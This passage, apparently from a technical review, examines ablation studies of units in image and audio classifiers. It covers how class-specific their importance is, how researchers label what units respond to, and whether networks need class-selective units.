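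Zhou and colleagues found in one AlexNet that the more selective a unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the class it affected most, and the less it reduced overall accuracy. The second result reproduced the finding of Morcos and colleagues.

Selectivity also helps predict which class a unit matters for. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet five times from different random starting weights. Using units from three of these networks, they trained a simple model to predict which class would be harmed most by removing a unit, given the unit's selectivity for each class. The model was right for 38% of units in the other two networks, compared with less than 0.3% for guessing evenly among the 365 classes. Because it was still wrong for most units, selectivity can't replace ablation as a way to find out what a unit does for the network.

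The networks also differed in their use of batch normalisation. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, but the original AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied did not have it, so one would expect larger effects on single classes in AlexNet. But ResNet18 includes batch normalisation as standard, and its units still mattered more for single classes than random mixtures did.

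The conclusion that researchers should be wary of selective units is still disputed. The class-level results are good evidence against ignoring these units, because a unit can barely affect overall accuracy and still determine whether the network recognises half of the waterfalls. Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the two papers together as studies that used different proxies for importance.

### Removing 20 units and keeping 20

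Bau and colleagues added a test that kept only the units most important for a class. They studied the 512 units in the last of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, after training the network on the 365 scene classes of Places. For each class, they removed the units one at a time and ranked them by how much accuracy fell on training images. They then removed whole sets of units and measured accuracy on separate validation images, so that chance features of those images could not affect which units were chosen.

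For "ski resort", removing the four most important units lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table gives the results for larger sets.

| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

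The other classes followed the same pattern. On average over all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 units reduced it by only 3.6 points.

In the table, accuracy over all classes is the share of images for which the network picks the right class out of 365. Accuracy on "ski resort" comes from a two-way test in which the network only has to separate ski resorts from other scenes. The test is balanced, so the score is the average of the share of ski resorts the network accepts and the share of other scenes it rejects. A network that never answered "ski resort" would score 50%.

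Suppose that the network labels an image "ski resort" when that class ranks highest, and that it almost never does so for other scenes. A score of 81.4% then means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, since the score is the average of that figure and the nearly 100% of other scenes that it correctly rejects. After the removal of 20 units, the score of 53.5% means that it recognises only about 7% of ski resorts, so it has almost stopped giving this answer.

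The rest of the layer may still contain information about ski resorts. If the ablation lowered the "ski resort" score by the same amount on every image, the network would usually choose another class for ski resorts, but they would still get higher "ski resort" scores than other scenes, and adding a constant to the score would restore the network's accuracy. Zero ablation can have an effect like this if the removed units are somewhat active on all images. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026), a paper on making networks forget a class, warns that accuracy can fall because the final layer suppresses an answer while the inner layers still encode the class. The removal test therefore shows that the network's answers depend on the 20 units, as concentration requires, but not that the rest of the layer lacks information about ski resorts.

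The small drop in overall accuracy is also weaker evidence of specificity than it seems. Average accuracy over the 365 classes fell from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the class accuracies fell by about 255 points in total. "Ski resort" can account for at most 100 of these points, and for only about 56 if its accuracy fell from 63% to 7%. The other classes must have lost at least 150 points between them. That could mean 150 classes lost one point each, or five classes lost 30 points each. The average would be the same in both cases, but only in the first would the network's other abilities have survived almost intact.

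The keep-only result is good evidence that 20 units in this layer are enough for the two-way test, but that test is much easier than picking the right class out of 365. Suppose a network could detect only snow, and five other classes were also snowy. It would accept every ski resort and 1.4% of the other scenes (5 of 364 classes), so it would score 99.3% without being able to tell a ski resort from a ski slope. A score of 77.7% therefore doesn't show that the 20 units contain everything the network needs to identify ski resorts among similar places.

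The kept units also serve other classes. If the network recognised every ski resort and nothing else, its accuracy over all classes would be 1 in 365, or 0.27%. Its actual accuracy was 2.1%, which is equivalent to recognising seven or eight classes perfectly, or a larger number partially. Bau and colleagues describe each unit as important to a set of classes, and different classes as relying on different, overlapping combinations of units.

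The test also does not show that the 20 units can work alone, because it removes units from only one layer. The 12 convolutional layers before it and the layers after it remain intact. Each of the 20 units computes its activation from the whole previous layer, which may use hundreds of units to provide the information that these 20 pass on. Testing whether a small part of the whole network is enough would require restricting every layer at once.

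### Units that matter for every class

Ghorbani and Zou found that importance was even more concentrated in Inception-v3, but the most important filters were not specific to a class. They ranked all 17,216 filters by their Shapley values for overall accuracy on ImageNet. Removing the top 10 lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing the top 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random filters had no effect, and performance broke down only after about 10% of the filters, or around 1,700, had been removed at random.

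Importance here is concentrated but not specific to one class, as in the imaginary animal classifier with the brightness unit. Many of the 100 most important filters are in the early layers, and the rest of the network uses their output.

Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters that matter for one class. They set aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, about 3,440, and ranked the rest by their contribution to recognising the class. In the four classes they show, "carousel", "zebra", "police van" and "dumbbell", removing the top 40 filters drastically reduced the network's ability to recognise the class, while overall accuracy stayed the same. Accuracy on "carousel" was 20% after they removed 10 filters and 8% after 20. These class-specific filters were more common in the deeper layers.

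Excluding the filters that contribute more to overall accuracy builds in some of the specificity. It also means that the 40 filters are not necessarily the ones on which the class depends most. Recognizing zebras may depend more heavily on some of the excluded filters, which the network also needs for other animals. It is more accurate to say that a few dozen of the filters that contribute relatively little to overall accuracy can be essential for one class.

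The stable overall accuracy rules out widespread damage, but it would barely fall if the network became much worse at recognising a few animals that look like zebras. The class tests are also small. Ghorbani and Zou used 25 images of each class to rank the filters and another 25 to test the effect, so each test image counts for 4 percentage points. The final accuracy of 8% on "carousel", or two images out of 25, is clearly a collapse, but small differences between such figures mean little.

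### A test on all ImageNet classes

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) ran both removal and keep-only tests on ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They first used integrated gradients to estimate how much each unit contributes to the highest class score on each image. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few recurring patterns, on these contributions. Each pattern is a group of units that tend to contribute to the output together. They used class labels only after training the autoencoder, to find the pattern that best matched each class.

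For the class "black widow", a kind of spider, the researchers combined the two best-matching patterns and removed 2% of the units. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes was largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected units, the network could accurately classify only black widows. Across the classes they sampled, this method destroyed recognition by removing fewer units than a version that looked for patterns in activations. This agrees with the earlier evidence that how strongly a unit responds is an imperfect guide to its importance.

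Removing units had a much stronger effect in the network's seventh block of layers than in its sixth. Contributions were also concentrated in fewer units in later layers than in early ones. So whether a few units appear to carry a class depends on which layers an experimenter tests.

Melander and colleagues cover many more classes than the four that Ghorbani and Zou illustrate. To check specificity, they measured the damage to a randomly chosen other class for each target class. When the target is the black widow, a random class out of 1,000 will seldom be another spider, so this check mostly misses the classes most likely to share units with the target. In a further test, the method could remove or preserve whole groups of related classes, which suggests that some sets of units serve a broader category. The researchers used the same set of validation images to find the patterns and to test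 them, so the effects might be smaller on new images.

### Transformers for images and sound

Evidence from transformers is more mixed. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. Attention layers exchange information between patches, and blocks of ordinary units, called MLP blocks, then process each patch separately. Each layer adds its result to the representation instead of replacing it, so information can bypass any one block. Removing a few units from the MLP blocks might therefore do less damage than in AlexNet.

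In an early test, *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) removed units from the MLP blocks of ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer. They used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 larger groups such as "fish" and "insects". For each group, they scored each unit by comparing its average activation on the group's images with its average on all the images, then removed enough units to lower accuracy on the group by a chosen amount. The removed sets contained 12.5% of the units on average, or about 4,600 units.

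This is far more than a handful, but the network may not need that many units for a group. Pochinkov and colleagues chose units by their activations, and they might have reached the same result with fewer if they had ranked units by the damage caused by removing them. They also removed units throughout the network, whereas Bau and colleagues counted the units in a single layer.

The damage was only partly specific, since removing the units for one group also tended to hurt related groups. Fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles lost accuracy together, as did insects and other invertebrates. Removing the units for group A could hurt group B more than removing those for B hurt A. When the researchers aimed for an 80% loss of accuracy instead of 50%, the damage became much less selective. They suspect that the attention layers, which they left intact, still supplied a strong signal about the target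 group, and that suppressing it required removing many more units.

The same method failed strikingly in one case on Mistral 7B, a language model. Pochinkov and colleagues selected units for different kinds of text and removed enough of them to lower next-word prediction accuracy by about 20%. Removing the units selected for European Parliament proceedings reduced accuracy on those proceedings to 78% of its original level, but removing the units selected for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on the proceedings to 44%. Units chosen for one kind of text can therefore matter more for another, and a test on only the kind of text they were chosen for would miss this.

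More recent studies report further signs of concentration in vision transformers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traces groups of connected units that represent a concept. Removing these groups lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random units. The method therefore finds important units, but because most random units matter little, this comparison can't show whether the selected units matter for one class or for all of them.

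Two other studies from 2025 bear more directly on classes. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* reports that, in most layers of a vision transformer, its method selects certain units much more often for images of a particular class. *ReMem* finds that, among the units that most affect a vision transformer's outputs, those in the later MLP blocks are highly predictive of the class label. It suggests that single units or small groups may act as experts that specialize largely by class. Neither finding shows that the units are specific to one class, which would require removing the units for that class and measuring the effect on other classes.

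Melander and colleagues also tested the removal of units from a vision transformer, ViT-B. Removing units chosen by their contributions was again more effective than removing units chosen by their activations, but less effective than in convolutional networks. This could mean that transformers spread class information more widely. Melander and colleagues point out that their method might also suit transformers less well, since they treated the patches like positions in a convolutional layer.

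In February 2026, Kawamura and colleagues tested an audio transformer that had learned from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden parts of them. The model has 12 layers with 3,072 units each. They looked for units that are active mainly for a few classes, using collections that included music, speech and everyday noises. On average they found about 102 such units per class, compared with 55 in a model of the same design trained on labelled sounds. These counts depend partly on the selection rule, which considers the most selective 1% or 2% of units in any model, however selective they are in absolute terms.

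The researchers tested whether the units matter by training a simple classifier on the model's output and setting selected units to zero. Removing the 22 units that "anger" and "happiness" share had larger effects than removing 22 random units, whose effects were scattered over the classes.

The result for music was different. Kawamura and colleagues removed 26 units that respond to both "classical" and "jazz", two genres that the classifier had identified with 100% accuracy. They report no loss of accuracy for either genre. Accuracy improved on "country" and "pop", while removing 26 random units changed nothing. They suggest that the model had relied too much on the classical and jazz units and had misclassified some country and pop music as a result.

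The 26 units clearly affect the classification of music, but the experiment doesn't show that the model needs them to recognise classical music or jazz. Both genres may have started with scores well above the alternatives, so the ablation could have lowered their scores without changing the model's answers. Comparing the scores before and after the ablation would show whether the units support the two genres, and removing more units would show when recognition begins to fail.

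## What the important units respond to

Ablating a unit can show that a network depends on it to recognise a class, but not what the unit responds to. Interpreting the unit also requires describing what it responds to and showing that the description explains which classes the network recognises less accurately without it.

### How researchers label a unit

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Zhou and colleagues also highlight the region of each image where the unit is active, so a viewer can see whether a unit activated by bedrooms responds to the bed or the lamp next to it.

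Another method, feature visualisation, synthesises an image by starting from a random one and changing its pixels little by little to raise the unit's activation. Ghorbani and Zou show such an image for each critical filter they present, next to the five photographs that activate the filter most.

Both methods leave it to a person to name what the images have in common. Concept masks make this automatic. They are images in which people have outlined and named what is visible, pixel by pixel. Researchers mark the pixels where the unit's activation exceeds a threshold and compare them with the pixels of each named concept. If $A$ is the set of pixels where the unit is active and $C$ the set that shows the concept, counted over all images, the score is the intersection over union:

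$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}$$

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, beds cover 1,500 pixels, and 500 pixels belong to both sets. The union then has 2,000 pixels, so the score is 500/2,000, or 0.25. Zhou and colleagues calculate this score for 1,198 concepts and label the unit with the highest-scoring concept.

This method can find only the concepts on its list. If the list contained "car" but not "wheel", a unit that detected wheels perfectly would get the label "car". If wheels took up a tenth of a car's area, the unit would score only 0.1 and look like a poor car detector.

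### Classes, parts, attributes and context

A unit can respond to a whole class, a part, an attribute or a relation between parts. One of the two filters that Ghorbani and Zou show for "dumbbell" detects the class itself by responding to the shape of a dumbbell. The wheel unit of Zhou and colleagues detects a part. The diagonal-stripe filter for "zebra" detects an attribute, as do many of the filters that matter for overall accuracy. Some of these filters in the early layers respond to black, white or vertical stripes, and some in the later layers respond to how colourful or crowded the whole picture is. The category a unit belongs to can depend on the network's classes. A unit that responds to beds detects a whole class in a network that classifies objects, but a part of a bedroom in one that classifies scenes.

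The other filter for "dumbbell" responds to people with bare arms. An arm isn't a part or attribute of a dumbbell, but Ghorbani and Zou think the filter matters because photographs of dumbbells often show someone lifting them. The filter is easy to describe, and the description explains why removing it does damage, but it detects the object's usual setting. The claim that important units capture attributes, parts and relations leaves out this kind of content. A network that relies on such a filter might do worse on a dumbbell lying on the floor.

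The trade-sign unit is a harder case for the claim. Removing it most impairs recognition of "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". Ambulances and tow trucks often have lettering on their sides and bottles have labels, but the three don't form a natural category. The unit can't distinguish them from each other, so the network must use other units to tell an ambulance from a bottle. A unit can therefore have a clear meaning and be crucial for recognising several categories without encoding any of them.

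Knowing what a unit responds to narrows down the classes that might suffer when it is removed, but which ones do suffer also depends on the rest of the network. Many objects carry lettering, for example, but removing the lettering unit does little harm to most of their classes, presumably because the network has enough other evidence for them.

### How well a label predicts the damage

Zhou and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, using their model for predicting which class a unit's removal would harm most. The two networks the model had not seen contained 512 units in total, 256 in each AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The model had been right for 195 of these units (38.08%) when it used class selectivity. It was right for 198 (38.67%) when it used each unit's overlap with the 1,198 concepts instead, and for 200 (39.06%) when it used both measures along with the correlation between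 a unit's activation and the predicted probability of each class.

Concepts therefore predict the damage about as well as class selectivity does, and far better than chance. Combining the measures hardly improves the prediction, so they probably carry much the same information.

Labels may still help explain the damage for the other 61% of units, because the test counted near misses as failures. Someone who knew that a unit responds to beds might predict that removing it would harm "bedroom" most, when it harms "youth hostel" more. Removing some units also causes only small drops in any class, so which of the 365 classes drops most is partly chance. But the test was generous in letting the model use a unit's scores for all 1,198 concepts, since a person usually sees only the single best label.

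Zhou and colleagues also found that the better a unit matches a concept, the more its removal tends to damage the class it affects most. This correlation was weaker than the one for class selectivity. They attribute this to concept-aligned units contributing to many classes, which fits the bed, wheel and trade-sign units.

Dropout during training made every class less dependent on single units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. It also greatly reduced the number of units there that matched a concept.

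### The handle of a mug

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations*, used a video of a rotating mug to find units that respond to its handle. They retrained the final layer of Inception-v3 to recognise 12 kinds of object, including mugs, cups and cars, and showed it the video, in which the mug makes two full turns. The handle sticks out at the side twice in each turn, so they looked among the 2,048 units of the last hidden layer for those whose activation rose and fell at the same rate. They then silenced these units, starting with the ones that fluctuated most, and tested the network on photographs from ImageNet.

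When Wang and colleagues silenced about 20 units, the probability of "mug" fell and that of "cup" rose slightly. The score for "car" changed no more than when they silenced random units. Most of the 20 or so units were active when the handle was visible, and a mug without its handle looks like a cup, so Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these units encode the handle.

The rise for "cup" is weaker evidence than it seems. The probabilities of all classes must add up to 1, so the probability of "cup" can rise even when its score falls. For example, if a picture scores 5 for "mug" and 4 for "cup", and far lower for every other class, "cup" has a probability of 27%. If an ablation lowers the two scores to 3 and 3.8, that probability rises to 69%. Wang and colleagues found that silencing the strongly fluctuating units lowered the score for "cup" as well. The result still suggests that the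 20 units favour "mug" over "cup", as handle units would. But a mug also looks wider when its handle is at the side, so a unit that responds to width would fluctuate in the same way. Testing the units on photographs of the same mugs with the handles edited out would distinguish the two explanations.

The score for "mug" kept falling until Wang and colleagues had silenced about 700 units, a third of the layer. They conclude that an ensemble of units represents an object's features. In the same network, a few units may be enough to change the choice between two similar classes, while hundreds contribute to the evidence that the object is a mug at all. An experimenter who measured only the network's final answer could mistake those few units for the whole code.

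### Attributes in a face-recognition network

Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, started with 40 attributes, such as "eyeglasses" and "pointy nose", and looked for units that encode them, rather than picking a unit and asking what it means. They used a ResNet50 trained only to tell people apart, without labels for these attributes. For each attribute, they trained a simple classifier on the network's activations. At the finest level, the classifier used a single neuron, which here means one filter at one position in the image.

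One such neuron predicted gender, eyeglasses or a hat with over 96% accuracy. A network trained specifically on attributes did less than 4 points better on each. Single neurons predicted other attributes much less accurately, with 70.5% for wavy hair and 65.3% for a pointy nose. Averaged over all 40 attributes, accuracy was 77.4% for the best neuron and 83.1% for the best entire layer.

This is good evidence that some attributes can be read from very few units. But Diniz and Schwartz did not ablate any neurons, so they can't tell whether the network uses these neurons to identify people or has others that could replace them. They did find that few neurons score highly for gender, so wide duplication seems less likely for that attribute.

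Their approach avoids inventing a label to fit a set of pictures, but it detects only the features the experimenters thought to test. A neuron that separates faces with glasses from faces without might also respond to beards, and a test for glasses alone would not reveal that.

They also averaged the 100 faces that most activated each of the eight best neurons for glasses, and not all of the averages showed glasses. Some neurons are least active when a person wears glasses, so anyone who looked only at the faces that activate them most would see ordinary faces and miss that these neurons help identify glasses.

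### Relations between parts

The best-known candidate for a unit that encodes a relation is the car unit in *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020). Its weights favour windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part, and they count against either in the wrong place. This finding comes from the network's weights, which are stronger evidence than a set of photographs.

Ordinary photographs aren't enough to show whether a unit encodes how a car's parts are arranged. Suppose a unit adds 1 for windows at the top and 1 for wheels at the bottom, subtracts 1 for either in the other place, and has a constant of −1, with negative results set to zero. A normal car gives it an activation of 1. With the wheels above the windows, the sum is −3, so the activation is 0. A second unit adds 1 for windows anywhere and 1 for wheels anywhere, with the same constant, so its activation is 1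 in both cases. Only the first unit encodes that the windows are above the wheels, but this is almost always true in ordinary photographs, so both units would have the same top-activating images and the same overlap with the concept "car".

To test whether the car unit responds to the arrangement of the parts or just their presence, an experimenter could swap the windows and wheels in pictures of cars and check whether the unit's activation falls sharply. The test needs two controls. The units for wheels and windows should still respond after the swap, because otherwise the editing may have made the parts unrecognisable. The car unit should also respond at the new position when the whole car is moved within the picture, since the parts keep their arrangement.

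Passing this test would show that the unit encodes the relation, but not that the network needs it to recognise cars. Showing that would require evidence that ablating the unit makes the network worse at telling normal cars from rearranged ones. If the network calls both "car" even with the unit intact, the unit encodes the relation but the relation doesn't affect the answer. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the two networks in the line-figure experiment recounted in *MindSet* were no more sensitive to a changed relation than to a moved part.

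*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the concept-mask method so that a label can combine several concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Such a label can describe a unit that responds to water but not to anything blue, or reveal that a unit responds to two unrelated things. But it can't express spatial relations such as "above" or "next to". The two car units would get the same label, such as "wheel or window", so a combined label is not evidence that a unit responds to how parts are arranged.

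In the mug experiment, some of the units that Wang and colleagues found are active when the handle is in front of the mug or behind it. The simpler explanation is that these units respond to a round body with nothing sticking out at the side, like that of a cup, rather than to the relation between handle and body.

None of these studies ablated a relational unit on its own and measured which classes lost accuracy. The evidence that important units capture relations is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they capture parts and attributes, and consists only of a convincing description of how one unit's weights are arranged.

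### How reliable the labels are

Most of the labels so far come from images that activate a unit extremely strongly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how much people learn from such images. Participants saw some examples that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The study covered 767 units in nine models. With natural photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthesised images helped less.

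This test used the most extreme photographs both as examples and as questions. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it on two models with new photographs from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthesised examples it was close to chance. They also cite Geirhos and colleagues (2023), who showed that synthesised images can be misleading.

Ablating a unit affects every image on which the unit is active, not only the few that activate it most. A label that correctly describes the unit's top nine photographs may therefore explain little of the drop in accuracy on a class.

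*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 80% also overstates how interpretable the units are, because people can get the answer right by working out what a unit does not respond to. To measure this, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. ResNet-50 had scored slightly higher than the transformer in the earlier study, 83% to 80%, but the transformer's score was further above its baseline.

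They then ran two tests without that shortcut on six vision transformers, with 377 participants whose answers passed the quality checks. In one, people clicked on the place in a new photograph where they thought a feature would be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features were those that contributed most to the model's prediction on a fixed set of images, so the study tests whether important components are interpretable. On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicking score was 86 for a standard transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four foundation models of similar size, which are trained on large general collections of data. People also agreed less about what the foundation models' features represent.

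Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they understood a feature. They gave the highest confidence ratings to DINOv2, a widely used model trained without labels, although it had the lowest score for clicking and the lowest agreement between descriptions. They evidently found some of its features clear but misunderstood them.

These figures are for features extracted with sparse autoencoders, and each feature may combine many units. Colin and colleagues chose such features because single units often respond to several unrelated things, so the scores may not apply to single units. Features that were active in a small region of the image were easier to interpret, which would make parts easier to interpret than something as diffuse as crowdedness. But this pattern is based on six models, and Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable relationship of this kind among single units.

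### Units with several meanings

Polysemantic units respond to several unrelated things. They are a problem for the interpretability step even when people can name each of those things, as with the imaginary unit for zebras and burgers. One explanation for these units is that networks represent more features than they have units.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for meaning in combinations of units instead. They scored each unit or combination by how similar its five most activating images are. In an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, combinations found by grouping similar activation patterns scored higher than single units, even when they started from the more interpretable half of the units. The score agreed reasonably well with human judgments only in early layers, so the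 result is weak evidence about later layers, where class-specific units are most common.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a polysemantic unit into parts without changing what the network computes. The method collects the cases that activate the unit most and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each case. If a unit responds to both dogs and violins, but through different earlier units, these contributions form separate clusters. The method then replaces the unit with one subunit per cluster and divides the incoming weights among the subunits, so that their inputs add up to exactly the original unit's input.

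To test which concept makes a unit important, an experimenter could ablate the dog subunit and leave the violin subunit in place. If only the dog subunit's removal harmed recognition of the "retriever" class, the description would explain the damage. The split depends on each concept having its own route through the previous layer, so a unit that detects dogs from either their faces or their legs might become two subunits, although a person would give it one label.

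### Labels chosen after the fact

A researcher who sees the images that activate a unit most strongly and the classes whose accuracy drops when it is removed can usually find a phrase that fits both. People may be too ready to see such patterns. Diniz and Schwartz cite an early result in which people found meaning even in random mixtures of units. The best reply is that single units match labelled concepts more closely than random mixtures do, a comparison that Zhou and colleagues mention.

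A stricter safeguard is to fix the label first and test it on new images. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) scores a label $e$ by how much it improves predictions of a unit's activation:

$$P(e)=\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[s(p_e(z),y(z))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[s(p_0(z),y(z))\bigr]$$

$z$ is a new image, $y(z)$ is the unit's response to it, $p_e(z)$ is the prediction from the label, $p_0(z)$ is a prediction made without useful information, and $s$ measures how good a prediction is. Suppose the task is to rank three images by activation. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. If the label "trade signs" gives the right order half of the time, its value is $1/2-1/6$, or about 0.33. A label that fits only the images it came from would have a value close to zero.

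A good score here would show that the label describes the unit's activations, but the argument also needs the label to explain which classes lose accuracy when the unit is ablated. The same formula could test this if $y$ were the drop in a class's accuracy instead of an activation. Someone who knew only that a unit responds to trade signs would have to predict, before the ablation, which classes would lose accuracy. They might well name "ambulance", but it is less obvious that they would name "pop bottle".

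## Whether networks need class-selective units

Ablating a unit can show that one trained network relies on it, but it doesn't show that recognition requires such a unit. AlexNet's other weights developed alongside its bed unit, and a network that never had one might recognise youth hostels just as well from a combination of other units.

Ablating a unit removes everything it contributes, not just its class selectivity. If ablating a selective unit lowers accuracy, the network may have depended on something else the unit contributes. If accuracy doesn't fall, another unit may carry the same information. For these reasons, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, instead trained networks to have units that were less or more class-selective than usual, and compared their accuracy with that of ordinary networks. If recognition requires selective units, networks that develop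 fewer of them should be less accurate.

### Training against class selectivity

The usual loss for training classifiers is the cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the right class a low probability. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term:

$$\text{loss}=\text{cross-entropy}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the units, taken first within each layer and then across layers, so that layers with many units don't dominate. A negative $\alpha$ adds selectivity to the loss, so training reduces selectivity, while a positive $\alpha$ makes training increase it. The size of $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect. The term leaves out the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective.

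Leavitt and Morcos trained each of three convolutional networks 20 times at every setting. The images came from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes. The table shows the results of penalising selectivity.

| Network and images | Mean selectivity without the penalty | Mean selectivity with the penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | up 2 points, from 51.6% to 53.6% |
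| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | no detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 (2.5 times lower) | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 (20 times lower) | down about 2 points |
| Version of VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 (5 times lower) | down 0.5 points |
| Version of VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | down about 1 point |

So these networks could lose most of their class selectivity with little or no drop in accuracy, and one of them became more accurate. Stronger penalties did eventually reduce accuracy. In ResNet18, it fell below its normal level once mean selectivity dropped under about 0.10.

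Even the weakest reward for selectivity significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and a strong one reduced it to about 25%. ResNet20's accuracy fell even faster. Leavitt and Morcos considered two other explanations. One was that the network had fewer working units, since many units in the rewarded ResNet20 had died, meaning that they were inactive for every image. But accuracy still collapsed with an activation function that prevents this. The other was that units scored highly by responding to only a handful of images. But most units in ResNet20 still responded to over 80% of images when accuracy had already fallen by 5%. They conclude that ordinary training produces about as much selectivity as a network can have before its accuracy suffers.

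These results are strong evidence that image classifiers don't need the usual amount of class selectivity, but weaker evidence that they can do without any highly selective units, because the selectivity figures are averages. In a layer of 100 units with a mean selectivity of 0.09, ten units could have a selectivity of 0.8 if the rest averaged 0.01. The ablation experiments found only a handful of important units per class, so even a few remaining highly selective units would matter. At a mean of 0.01, the layer could contain only about one such unit, but by then ResNet20 had lost 2 points of accuracy.

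Selectivity also affects how well networks classify altered images. In a plain-language account of the research, Meta AI (2020) reports that less selective networks were more robust to blur and noise, but less robust to images deliberately manipulated to cause errors.

### Whether the selectivity moved to combinations of units

A network could keep the penalty low and still be selective for a class through a weighted sum of many units. Each unit would then have a low selectivity score, but a later layer could still use the sum to identify the class. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

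For the first, they used canonical correlation analysis, which compares the activations in two networks while ignoring rotations and other reversible linear changes. If the penalty had only rotated the activations, a penalised network should resemble an ordinary one as closely as two penalised networks resemble each other. Penalised networks resembled ordinary ones less than they resembled each other at every penalty strength except the weakest one in ResNet18. The penalty therefore changed what the layers represent, although this comparison can't show that the change was a loss of class selectivity.

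In the second, more direct check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotated set of axes with the highest possible class selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single ones. However, the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that these layers may be protected from the penalty because they are so close to the output.

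Each class score is a combination of the units just below the output, and in an accurate classifier it has to be higher for images of its class than for most other images. Training can therefore influence only whether these class-selective combinations line up with single units.

A network could also lower its score by adding a constant to a unit's activations. A unit that averages 0.9 on zebras and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. If every activation rises by 10, the averages become 10.9 and 10.1 and the selectivity falls to 0.04, yet the next layer can recover the original activations by subtracting 10. Leavitt and Morcos repeated their measurements with a score that such a shift doesn't affect, which is the largest share of a unit's most activating images that belongs to one class. The penalty lowered this score too.

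The researchers also applied the penalty to only part of the network. Penalising the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little or no difference to ResNet20. Penalising the last three improved ResNet18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet20 less accurate. Class selectivity therefore seems to be more useful near the output, which is also where Zhou and colleagues and Bau and colleagues found single units that matter for particular classes.

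### Selective units in the first epochs of training

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examined why networks develop selective units if they can do without most of them. The study followed ResNet-50 through 90 epochs (passes through all the training images) on ImageNet. ResNet-50's layers form four successive modules, which here is just the designers' name for blocks of layers.

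Selectivity rose sharply in all four blocks within the first epoch, mostly during the first 2,000 batches of images. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the first three blocks and levelled off at between 0.2 and 0.4, but it stayed high in the last block, at about 0.7.

Ranadive and colleagues then ablated units at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third blocks, this did more damage in the early epochs than later on, and in the second the trend was less clear. But removing random units did even more damage in all three blocks at every epoch, so the selective units there were never more important than a typical unit. In the last block, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

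To find out whether training needs the early rise, the researchers applied a strong penalty on selectivity ($\alpha=-20$) to the first three blocks. Applying it from the start lowered accuracy, which had not recovered after 60 epochs. The network did almost as well as one without the penalty when they waited until epoch 5, and waiting a single epoch avoided most of the loss.

Ranadive and colleagues think the selective units in a trained network's early and middle layers are left over from this first phase. They found that early and late layers represent images in similar ways at first, which suggests that the whole network is close to a linear function at that point. In their view, the layers jointly learn crude shortcuts from image to class, and the late layers use the class-selective features of the early ones. As the network learns better solutions, these features become less important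 but don't disappear completely.

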